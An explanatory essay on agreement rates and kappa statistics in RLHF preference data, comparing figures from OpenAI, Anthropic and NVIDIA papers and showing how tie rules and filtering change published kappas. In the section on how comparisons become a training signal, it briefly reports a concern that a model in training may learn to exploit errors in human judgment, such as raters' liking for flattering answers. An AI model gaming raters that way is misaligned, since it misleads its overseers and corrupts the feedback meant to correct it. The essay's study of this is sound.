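# What published agreement rates say about human preference data, and whether they can show that raters were fooled

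## What does an agreement rate measure?

Preference data record which of two or more language model responses a person judged better. AI companies use these data to train and test chatbots. Papers call the people who judge the responses labelers, annotators or crowdworkers; "rater" here means any of them. Two raters often pick different responses from the same pair. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons judged by both raters on which they give the same answer. In early papers on training language models with preference data, the rate tends to be near 70 percent.

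Two raters can disagree without either being mistaken, and they can also agree on something false. An agreement rate of 70 percent therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the judgments are correct and the other 30 percent are mistakes.

### How comparisons become a training signal

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, known as RLHF, as trial-and-error learning in which human judgments replace a reward formula written by an engineer. Developers turned to it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, gives the intuition behind the method, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

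InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, is the usual example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and showed them a prompt with between four and nine responses to rank. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these comparisons they trained a reward model, a program that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

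P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give each response a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, and the reward model scores each one in place of human raters. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to favor higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

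Raters' mistakes can therefore pass into the finished model. The reward model has no other information about which response was better, so a wrong choice counts as much in training as a right one. The harm depends on whether other raters make the same mistake. Suppose many people judge one pair and a share *s* of them prefer A. The reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). If half prefer each response, the gap is zero, so random errors mostly weaken the signal. If nine in ten prefer a response with a flaw they have missed, the gap is 2.2 points in favor of the flawed response, and the language model learns to write more like it. A mistake that many raters make on the same item in the same direction is a shared error. Lambert lists several human biases that can pass into the final model this way, including a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the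 user. Kaufmann and colleagues also report a concern from the debate over RLHF that a system in training may learn to exploit errors in human judgment.

### Whose agreement with whom

Papers report at least three different rates as "agreement". The 72.6 percent for InstructGPT is the rate at which the contractors who produced its training data agreed with one another. The 63 percent that Anthropic reported in 2022 is the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues also cite earlier work on summarization, in which researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

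Agreement between raters is evidence about whether another person from the same rater pool, meaning a group recruited in the same way, would have given the same label. Agreement between raters and researchers is closer to a test of whether the raters have adopted the standard of the people who wrote the instructions. It tests correctness only if the researchers are themselves correct. Agreement between researchers is an imperfect ceiling for the other two rates. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that experts who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know the purpose of the study very well, rather than because the written instructions are clear. Similar percentages for researchers and raters can therefore have quite different causes.

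The agreement rate between two raters is the number of comparisons on which they gave the same answer, divided by the number they both judged. With more than two raters, researchers usually calculate the share of pairs of raters who agree. If three raters split two to one on a comparison, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the comparison contributes 33 percent to the average. A researcher who instead counted how often a rater sided with the majority would get 67 percent from the same three answers.

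### Allowing for chance

Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way comparisons. So 70 percent is a good deal less impressive than it sounds, and statisticians have devised several coefficients that take the coin-toss portion out. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the agreement found beyond chance divided by the most there could have been. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. For each possible answer, the share of the time that one rater gave it is multiplied by the share of the time that the other did, and chance agreement is the sum of these products.

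When both raters choose each of two options half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula reduces to

kappa = 2 × agreement rate − 1

Assuming an even split, InstructGPT's 72.6 percent becomes a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63 percent becomes 0.26. The companies did not publish these kappas. A modest imbalance changes the result somewhat. In a worked example from Artstein and Poesio, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and agree on 70. One uses the "statement" label 30 times and the other 40 times, so chance agreement is 0.54 and kappa is 0.35. An even split would have given 0.40. Kappa also depends on the number of options. With three options used equally, chance agreement falls to a third, and 70 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.55.

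It is harder to say whether 0.45 is good. It counts as "moderate" on a scale common in medicine. Computational linguists have mostly wanted at least 0.8, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. On evenly split two-way comparisons, those thresholds correspond to agreement rates of 90 and about 84 percent. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". The linguists took their thresholds from content analysis, where the people who sort texts into categories are supposed to agree. It isn't obvious that raters should agree on which of two letters to a landlord is nicer.

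On many rating forms the rater also marks how much better one response is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no middle and so no ties. Under plain kappa, a 4 against a 5 is as complete a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa replaces this all-or-nothing count with the squared distance between the two marks:

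weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons that one rater marked *i* and the other marked *j*, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and the sums run over every combination of marks. A gap of one step has a weight of 1, and a gap of four steps has a weight of 16. This weighting can change kappa a lot. If two raters use all five points equally often, give identical marks half the time, and are one step apart the other half, their plain kappa is 0.38 and their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.88.

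Two other coefficients turn up in this literature:

- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, for any number of raters, with gaps in the data allowed and with whatever measure of distance between answers suits the task.
- Gwet's coefficient, or AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, which for two options is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of answers that go to one of them.

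The word "kappa" is ambiguous. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, notes that it may refer to Cohen's coefficient or to one by Fleiss based on a different notion of chance, and asks researchers to specify which they used.

### When one answer is much more common

Kappa can produce strange values when raters give one answer nearly all the time. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 responses and label each one "harmful" or "fine". In each row below, they agree on 90 responses, and each rater labels five of the other ten "harmful". The rows differ only in how common the "harmful" label is.

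| Both mark harmful | Both mark fine | They differ | Agreement rate | Chance agreement (for kappa) | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, each rater marks 95 percent of responses as fine. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so 90 percent agreement is slightly worse than chance.

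*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) shows the same pattern in real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a trial had randomized individuals or whole communities, but almost every answer was "individuals" and kappa was 0.04. They agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a trial was of good or poor quality, where the answers divided more evenly, and kappa was 0.74. With only 57 trials, the first kappa is so uncertain that its confidence interval covers the entire scale from −1 to 1, but the contrast is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

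Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Gwet thinks it is, because most ratings are not guesses, and a formula that treats them as guesses overstates chance agreement when one answer dominates. Zec and colleagues go further and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. They argue that if nearly everything belongs in one category, a rater can score high agreement by putting everything there, so the real test is whether two raters find the same rare cases. They show that when rare cases and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave.

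For judging AI responses, Artstein and Poesio seem to have the stronger argument when the rare label is the one that matters. The two raters in the bottom row never flagged the same response as harmful, yet their AC1 is 0.89. In Gwet's own example, two raters agree on 94.4 percent of 125 cases but never on a negative rating, and Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Anyone relying on those raters to catch the rare cases would want to know that they never agree on one. AC1 is a more reasonable choice when both labels matter equally and one is simply more common.

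In a preference comparison, the split between categories can depend on how the analyst records the answers. Suppose two raters compare an old model with a new one, and each independently prefers the new model 90 percent of the time. They agree on 82 percent of comparisons. If the analyst records each answer as "new" or "old", chance agreement is also 82 percent and kappa is zero. If the software shows the responses in random order and the analyst records "left" or "right", each answer occurs half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, and kappa is 0.64. The raters made the same choices in both cases. The zero means that they do not agree about *which* comparisons the old model wins, and the 0.64 means that they agree far more than people clicking blindly would. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the categories were. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some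 common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that, for reasons of this kind, kappas from different studies are comparable only in broad terms.

### Differing and being fooled

None of these coefficients carries any information about *why* two raters gave different answers. There are two conditions worth keeping apart.

Raters can disagree because they differ in taste or in how they read the task. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert presents two short poems by different AI models about an optimistic goldfish. One is in neat rhyming couplets, and the other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. A rater might prefer the couplets or the joke, and further checking would not show either choice to be wrong. Lambert also compares the response "Paris" with a longer one that adds some history and the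 Eiffel Tower. Raters who think the user wanted a quick fact will prefer the first, and those who think the user was curious will prefer the second. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could misjudge what a user wanted.

In the other condition, a rater is fooled, meaning that they approve or prefer a response because they missed a flaw or falsehood that they would have rejected. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, the middle value once they are in order. Response A has tidy comments, a friendly explanation and a worked example in which the program returns 5 for the list 2, 5, 9. But the program never sorts the list, so it returns 2 instead of 5 when given 9, 2, 5. Response B is three bare lines of code that sort the numbers first and always work. A rater checks the example in response A, sees that 5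 is right, and prefers A. They would have chosen B if they had noticed the missing step.

The words "would have rejected" in that definition exclude raters who knowingly choose a flawed response. A rater who sees that response A never sorts the list, and still prefers it for the clear explanation, has unusual priorities but has not been fooled. A rater who knows that both responses are wrong and picks the less wrong one has not been fooled either. Lambert notes that the chosen response in preference data is often only better than the alternative shown, and is not necessarily correct. The definition also doesn't require intent on the model's part, so an accidental bug can fool a rater as well as a deliberate one.

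Agreement statistics don't distinguish between these cases. Two raters disagree if only one of them catches the bug, just as with the goldfish, and they agree if both miss it.

### Reliability and validity

Statisticians have long distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability means that raters label consistently, so a new set of raters with the same instructions would produce much the same labels, while validity means that the labels are right. Agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity, and only under certain conditions. Artstein requires that the raters follow written guidelines, come from a well-defined population and work independently, so that their agreement reflects a shared understanding of the guidelines rather than discussion of particular cases.

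For labels that have a correct value, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If two people give contradictory labels, at least one label is wrong or, as Artstein and Poesio add, the labeling scheme does not suit the material. The scheme is arguably unsuitable when it asks which goldfish poem is better, as though there were a fact to find. Even when two observers agree, they "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong", as Artstein and Poesio put it.

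Establishing validity therefore requires evidence from outside the ratings. Geijer and colleagues make this point about radiology, where studies of image quality often have no reference standard, so researchers measure whether the readers of the images agree. Some preference data have a similar problem. Anyone can find out which median program was better by running the code on an unsorted list, but there is no such test for the poems. A developer can only ask whether the raters' tastes resemble those of the people who will use the model.

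## What agreement rates did the early papers report?

Five papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022 give agreement rates for the people who judged their models' responses. The main rates on two-way comparisons range from 63 to 77 percent. They are hard to compare because the researchers measured agreement between different groups of people, chose their raters in different ways, and had different rules for raters who couldn't decide.

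### Picking the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two involved summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a rater saw four responses and picked the best. Two people choosing at random would agree 25 percent of the time, so an agreement rate of 50 percent is twice the chance level here, though it would be no better than chance if raters chose between two responses.

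The researchers checked agreement on two of the tasks after they had collected the data. For one question in every twenty, they had collected answers from five raters. Two of the paper's authors then answered a sample of 100 of these questions. On cheerful continuations, raters agreed with each other 38 percent of the time and with an author 44 percent of the time, while the two authors agreed 62 percent of the time. On Reddit summaries, the corresponding rates were 46, 38 and 61 percent.

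These figures are below the usual 70 percent mostly because chance agreement is lower with four options than with two. If people pick each of the four positions equally often, the authors' 61 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.48, the same as 74 percent agreement on an evenly split two-way comparison. The authors were therefore about as consistent as the people in the later papers. The raters were less consistent, since their 46 percent on Reddit summaries corresponds to about 64 percent on a two-way comparison, and their 38 percent on cheerful continuations to about 59 percent. The conversion is rough, because picking the best of four is a different task from choosing between two.

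Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the raters. It taught the task to a few trusted people and collected questions that several of them answered the same way. It then mixed these questions into freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. So freelancers kept their jobs mainly by matching other raters, and less by matching the researchers' own answers.

The model trained on Reddit summaries copied whole sentences from the post 71 percent of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. If many raters used the same shortcut, they would agree with each other more often than with the authors. On Reddit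 summaries, they agreed with each other 46 percent of the time and with the authors 38 percent. This evidence is thin, however, because the 38 percent figure has a margin of 5 points, and on cheerful continuations raters agreed with the authors more often than with each other.

### Training raters to match the researchers

A year later, several of the same people tried to fix the mismatch, again using Reddit summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defined a good summary as one the researchers themselves judged good, and used raters because the researchers didn't have time to make enough judgments themselves. During paid training, new raters sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, answered questions in a shared chat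 room, and fired the lowest performers as the project went on. The paper therefore reports agreement with researchers among raters who had been selected partly for that agreement.

The raters now compared two summaries at a time, so chance agreement was 50 percent. They agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 percent of the time. The margins are one standard error, so a 95 percent interval for agreement among researchers runs from about 65 to 81 percent. That range includes the raters' 77 percent, so the difference does not show that the raters had become better than the researchers who taught them.

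Two other choices affect these rates. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers excluded every comparison on which either person was indifferent. This removed many of the closest calls, where people are most likely to disagree. The researchers also limited the two main figures to pairs of summaries written by one fairly small model, because they had labeled more of those than of anything else. Across all the data used to train the reward model, they estimated that raters agreed with researchers 73 ± 3 percent of the time, and raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

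The range within the paper is more informative than any of these averages. Agreement with researchers ran from about 65 percent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model after RLHF, and the easiest were between a summary from a model without RLHF and one written by a person. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 to 80 percent of the time over a similar range of difficulty, and about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed and so no longer judged independently. The rates from one team working on one task therefore vary more than the main figures across the five papers.

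Where they had enough shared comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues also took the most common answer among three raters, which raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. A simple model gives nearly the same gain. If every rater and researcher independently picks the more popular response 83 percent of the time, two of them will agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three raters will agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement was random and would average out with more raters. The model treats all comparisons as equally hard, which they weren't, so the close match may be partly luck. Taking the majority also moves the label toward the popular answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The researchers usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

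### Half credit for ties

WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The researchers hired 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree. Each contractor first did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every contractor. They agreed with the contractors 74 percent of the time, and the contractors agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

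A comparison took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, raters marked how well the references supported each claim before choosing between the answers, although for most of the project this step was optional in nine out of ten comparisons. Raters judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, and did not have to research the facts themselves. Two raters could therefore follow the instructions and agree on an answer that repeated an error from a respectable website.

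Raters could call two answers equally good. When one rater did so and the other chose one of the answers, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement, while Stiennon's team would have excluded the comparison. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same answer in 60 pairs and different answers in 20, and in the other 20 only one of them calls a tie. The agreement rate is 75 percent if the ties are excluded, 70 percent if they get half credit, and 60 percent if only exact matches count.

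The tie rule also changes the chance level. Suppose raters answer at random, calling a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise picking each side equally often. They would score 52 percent with half credit but only 36 percent with exact matching. The 73 percent for raters in WebGPT and the 72 percent for raters in the summarization data are close, but they come from different calculations.

### InstructGPT's two rater pools

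Ouyang and colleagues reported a second agreement rate for InstructGPT, which people quote less often than the 72.6 ± 1.5 percent figure. They hired a separate group of "held-out" raters, who produced no training data, to find out whether the model would please people whose choices it had not learned from. These raters agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time.

The researchers had screened only the first group. Candidates for the training group flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff for each. The held-out raters, who came from the same suppliers, took no such test, yet they agreed with each other almost five points more often. The margins here are 95 percent intervals,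 so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

One possible reason is that the test selected for agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to harmful text, rather than for agreement between raters. I suspect the responses being compared mattered more. The held-out raters only evaluated models, which ranged from plain GPT-3 to finished versions of InstructGPT, so one response was often clearly better. Most of the training comparisons used responses from models at a similar stage of development. If the 72.6 percent comes mainly from those comparisons, the training raters had a harder job. In the summarization work, a difference in difficulty could change agreement by well over five points.

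The instructions also changed. The researchers told raters labeling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Suppose a user asks for a biography of a minor composer, and one response is detailed and lively but invents half of the composer's career, while the other is accurate but thin. A rater following the training instructions could reasonably pick the first, but a rater following the evaluation instructions should pick the second. A label in the InstructGPT training data that favors a false response may therefore come from a rater who missed the falsehood or from one who saw it and followed the instructions.

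Most comparisons were labeled by only one rater because of cost, so the agreement rate can only come from the rest. Raters could also rank responses as tied, and the labeling interface encouraged this when two seemed similar in quality. The researchers dropped these ties before training the reward model. If they also left ties out of the agreement rate, the chance level is 50 percent.

### Leaving raters to their own judgment

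Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller set they had checked closely. They selected raters by their writing rather than by agreement. Of the roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers, who had produced about 80 percent of the data, they kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, assuming that good writers would also be good judges.

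Bai and colleagues later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five points at 95 percent confidence. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the rest of the test data. But they had already dropped every comparison on which the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, which should have raised agreement.

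Anthropic's researchers contrasted their 63 percent with the rates in the summarization and InstructGPT papers. The contrast with summarization is fair, but InstructGPT's rates measure how often raters agreed with each other rather than with researchers. Anthropic's figure is at least ten points below its closest counterparts, which are the 73 to 77 percent for summaries and the 74 percent for WebGPT.

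It is hard to tell how much of this shortfall reflects careless rating. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and continued the conversation with whichever response they chose. Researchers reading the exchange afterward had to guess what the crowdworkers had meant to ask, so some of the disagreement may come from misread requests. But the crowdworkers were not simply better informed than the researchers, since they did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with dead links.

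The data were useful despite the low agreement rate. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It had been trained only on the crowdworkers' choices in these conversations and, before that, on other preference data. The improvement resembles the gain from combining three raters, since a model trained on thousands of choices can average out some of the random errors in individual choices.

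### The figures side by side

| Paper | Who was compared | Agreement rate | Chance level | Ties | Choice of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful continuations | Raters with raters; authors with raters; authors with authors | 38 ± 2%; 44 ± 5%; 62 ± 5% | 25% | None; raters picked one of four | Scale AI dropped freelancers who did badly on questions where trusted raters agreed |
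| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Raters with raters; authors with raters; authors with authors | 46 ± 2%; 38 ± 5%; 61 ± 5% | 25% | None; raters picked one of four | Same |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries by one model | Raters with researchers; researchers with researchers | 77 ± 2%; 73 ± 4% | 50% | Left out | Paid training, then a minimum level of speed and agreement with researchers |
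| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | Raters with researchers; raters with raters | 73 ± 3%; 72% | 50% | Left out | Same |
| Nakano and colleagues | Researchers with raters; raters with raters | 74%; 73% | Slightly above 50% | Half an agreement if only one person called a tie | Paid trial that researchers checked by hand |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training raters | Raters with raters | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 50% if ties are left out | Allowed; dropped before reward model training | Screening test with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers |
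| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out raters | Raters with raters | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 50% if ties are left out | Allowed | Same suppliers, no screening test |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | 50% | None; weakest preferences dropped | Quality of writing, with no filter on agreement |

The margins in the table are one standard error for Stiennon's team and 95 percent intervals for InstructGPT, so margins of the same size do not indicate the same precision.

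Across the two-way rates, two people picked the same response between six and eight times in ten, which is clearly better than chance but far from unanimous. In the two papers that report both agreement among raters and agreement between raters and researchers on similar material, the two rates were about the same. This is weak evidence that the raters had no widespread shortcut of their own, because such a shortcut would tend to push agreement among raters above their agreement with researchers. The comparison can't detect mistakes that the researchers made too. None of the rates in the table compares raters with a reference answer, meaning a judgment made by a better method than ordinary rating.

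The similarity is also partly a coincidence. A rate near 73 percent can come from raters whom researchers coached and selected for agreement, from raters who spent ten minutes checking references, or from raters who ranked up to nine responses to a customer's prompt. The choice of responses may matter as much as the choice of raters, and the results in *Llama 2* (2023) are consistent with this. For its human evaluations, Meta's researchers had three raters judge each comparison and measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient instead of a percentage. The coefficient was higher when one model was clearly better, as when a Llama 2 model faced Falcon, than when the two were close, as when Llama 2's largest chat model faced ChatGPT. A developer could therefore raise its published agreement by testing against a weaker model, without changing its raters.

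### Figures that are easy to misquote

Several numbers in these papers are easy to attach to the wrong thing:

- The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the rates at which the authors agreed with raters. The fuller table in its appendix gives these as the rates between raters, and puts the rates between authors and raters at 44 and 38 percent. The table is the better source, since it sets out all six rates with their margins.
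- InstructGPT's 72.6 and 77.3 percent are overall rates for a mixture of tasks. About 46 percent of the customer prompts behind its reward model asked for open-ended writing, and about 4 percent asked for summaries. Neither rate can be broken down into a figure for summarization, coding or any other task, so anyone who quotes a per-task InstructGPT rate needs another source for it.
- Reward model accuracy often falls in the same range as human agreement, but it measures how often a program predicts one person's choice. In an InstructGPT experiment, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other raters 69.6 percent of the time. *Llama 2* gives an average accuracy of 63.2 percent for its helpfulness reward model on Meta's own helpfulness data. That average runs from 80.7 percent where the rater thought one response significantly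 better down to 54.7 percent where the rater saw almost no difference or was unsure.

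## Why can similar data give a kappa of 0.3 or 0.9?

Published kappas for preference data range from about 0.27 to 0.89, mostly because some researchers calculate kappa from every rating they collected, while others first discard the ratings that disagreed most. The published figures also depend on the rules for ties, the wording of the question, and the targets that raters have to meet.

### How NVIDIA arrived at 0.890

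The chipmaker NVIDIA has released a series of public datasets for training reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe one with about 40,000 comparisons, judged by more than 6,400 people. Each rater marked a pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so nobody could call a tie, but a rater could declare that neither response was valid. The researchers then worked through four steps:

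1. They collected marks from three to five people per comparison, each working independently.
2. They removed every comparison that at least one rater had called invalid.
3. They kept the three marks closest to one another and dropped any others.
4. They removed the comparison if those three marks were still more than 2 points apart.

The quadratic-weighted kappa of what remained was 0.890. The paper's main text gives no kappa for the marks as the raters first gave them.

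Suppose five raters mark a comparison −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. They form ten pairs, and four of those pairs agree on which response is better, so the agreement rate is 40 percent. When the researchers keep only the three closest marks (1, 2 and 2), agreement on direction rises to 100 percent because the calculation excludes the two people who preferred the first response. The training label changes too. All five marks average 0.4, which rounds to no preference, but the three that were kept average 1.67, which rounds to 2, or "better".

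Step 4 can't guard against this when a comparison has five marks. At least three of the five must fall on the same side of zero, and marks on the same side are never more than 2 points apart. Those three marks therefore always pass, and the comparison is kept however much the five people disagree.

Keeping only the marks that agree best can give even random ratings a high kappa. Suppose five raters ignore the responses and click one of the six marks at random. Their kappa is zero. If the researchers keep the three closest marks for each comparison, they lose no comparisons, and the weighted kappa rises to about 0.89. (It is about 0.83 if the software counts the jump from −1 to 1 as one step instead of two.) This happens because kappa's correction for chance assumes that nobody selected the marks for agreeing. NVIDIA's raters were surely not clicking at random, but we can't tell that from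 their filtered kappa of 0.890.

With three random raters, step 3 drops nothing and step 4 removes 72 percent of the comparisons. The share of data lost can therefore be a better sign of trouble than the kappa.

### The same marks before and after

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported kappa at each stage of filtering for an earlier dataset with the same scale. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw marks. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three closest marks for each comparison and removed the 10 percent of comparisons where these were more than 2 points apart. They then dropped the 22 percent of remaining comparisons whose average mark rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878.

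Dropping the zeros also drops every remaining comparison where the three raters disagreed about which response was better. The remaining marks for each comparison are within 2 points of each other, so the only possible marks on opposite sides of zero are −1 and 1, and any three marks that include both have an average that rounds to zero. In the final data the raters therefore always agree, by construction, on which response is better, and the 0.878 reflects only their differences over *how much* better it was.

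Every comparison that failed the 2-point rule also had marks on both sides of zero. Adding the two groups of removed comparisons together shows that the three closest raters failed to agree on a winner in about 30 percent of comparisons, a figure the paper does not give.

Raters for the original HelpSteer2 data (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) answered a different question. They scored each response separately on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each response, and two more joined if the first three were more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. Kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and kept only the three closest scores, and the vendor reviewed the work and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Removing the roughly 10 percent of samples with helpfulness scores still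 more than 2 points apart raised it to 0.791. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations. Some of the first rise was probably real improvement, since clearer guidelines should help people rate more consistently, but the published figures do not separate this from the effect of removing scores and raters.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 from the individual ratings, including those that NVIDIA had left out of its public release. For MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, they calculated 0.268. They attribute most of the disagreement to taste and unclear prompts rather than to raters' errors.

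| Dataset | What raters gave | What the researchers had removed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | A preference, with ties allowed | Nothing | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Separate scores, which researchers later subtracted | Nothing | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Separate helpfulness scores | Nothing (early in collection) | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Same | Outlying scores and untrusted raters, after clearer guidelines | 0.706 |
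| HelpSteer2 | Same | Also samples with scores over 2 points apart | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | A preference, with no ties | Only marks of "neither is valid" | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Same | Also all but the three closest marks, and spreads over 2 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Same | Also averages that round to zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | A preference, with no ties | Comparisons anyone called invalid, all but the three closest marks, and spreads over 2 | 0.890 |

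The fair comparison for measuring the effect of filtering is between 0.489 and 0.878, because both come from the same directly stated preferences. The 0.389 comes from subtracting one response's score from the other's, so filtering can't be credited with the whole difference between 0.389 and 0.878. Subtraction can hide a preference, because a rater who gives both responses a 3 has a difference of zero even if they like one better. When two responses had the same overall helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. A difference between scores also contains the noise in both of them.

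NVIDIA's comparison between datasets has a similar problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists its 0.890 beside 0.878 for the 9,125 comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. But the earlier paper reports 0.878 only for the 7,118 comparisons left after the zeros were removed, and 0.843 for all 9,125. The newer analysis keeps the zeros, so 0.843 seems to be the right figure to compare, which would make the improvement larger than the table suggests.

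Two datasets with identical filters can still have different kappas if raters in one place their marks further from the middle of the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual comparisons and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the other three groups. The multilingual marks bunched near the middle, while the others peaked around −2 and 2. When marks are further from the middle, the squared gap expected by chance grows, which raises weighted kappa even if raters are no closer to one another. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the average squared gap between raters at about 0.9 for both the multilingual and the general comparisons, so the multilingual raters seem to have agreed about as closely as the general ones.

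A different vendor supplied the multilingual raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the others, may have trained people to give stronger judgments. They also suspect that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less in quality. If training is the reason, a vendor could raise its kappa by teaching raters to give stronger judgments.

### What to do with a tie

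*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) compared trained in-house raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of responses. Each group could call the first response better, the same or worse, and their answers matched 70 percent of the time. Counting only "better" and "worse" votes raised the rate to 77 percent, with 6.5 percent of answers directly opposed. The remaining 16.5 percent must involve a tie on one side. Excluding those would raise agreement to about 92 percent, so the rate for the same answers can range from 70 to 92 percent depending on how ties are handled.

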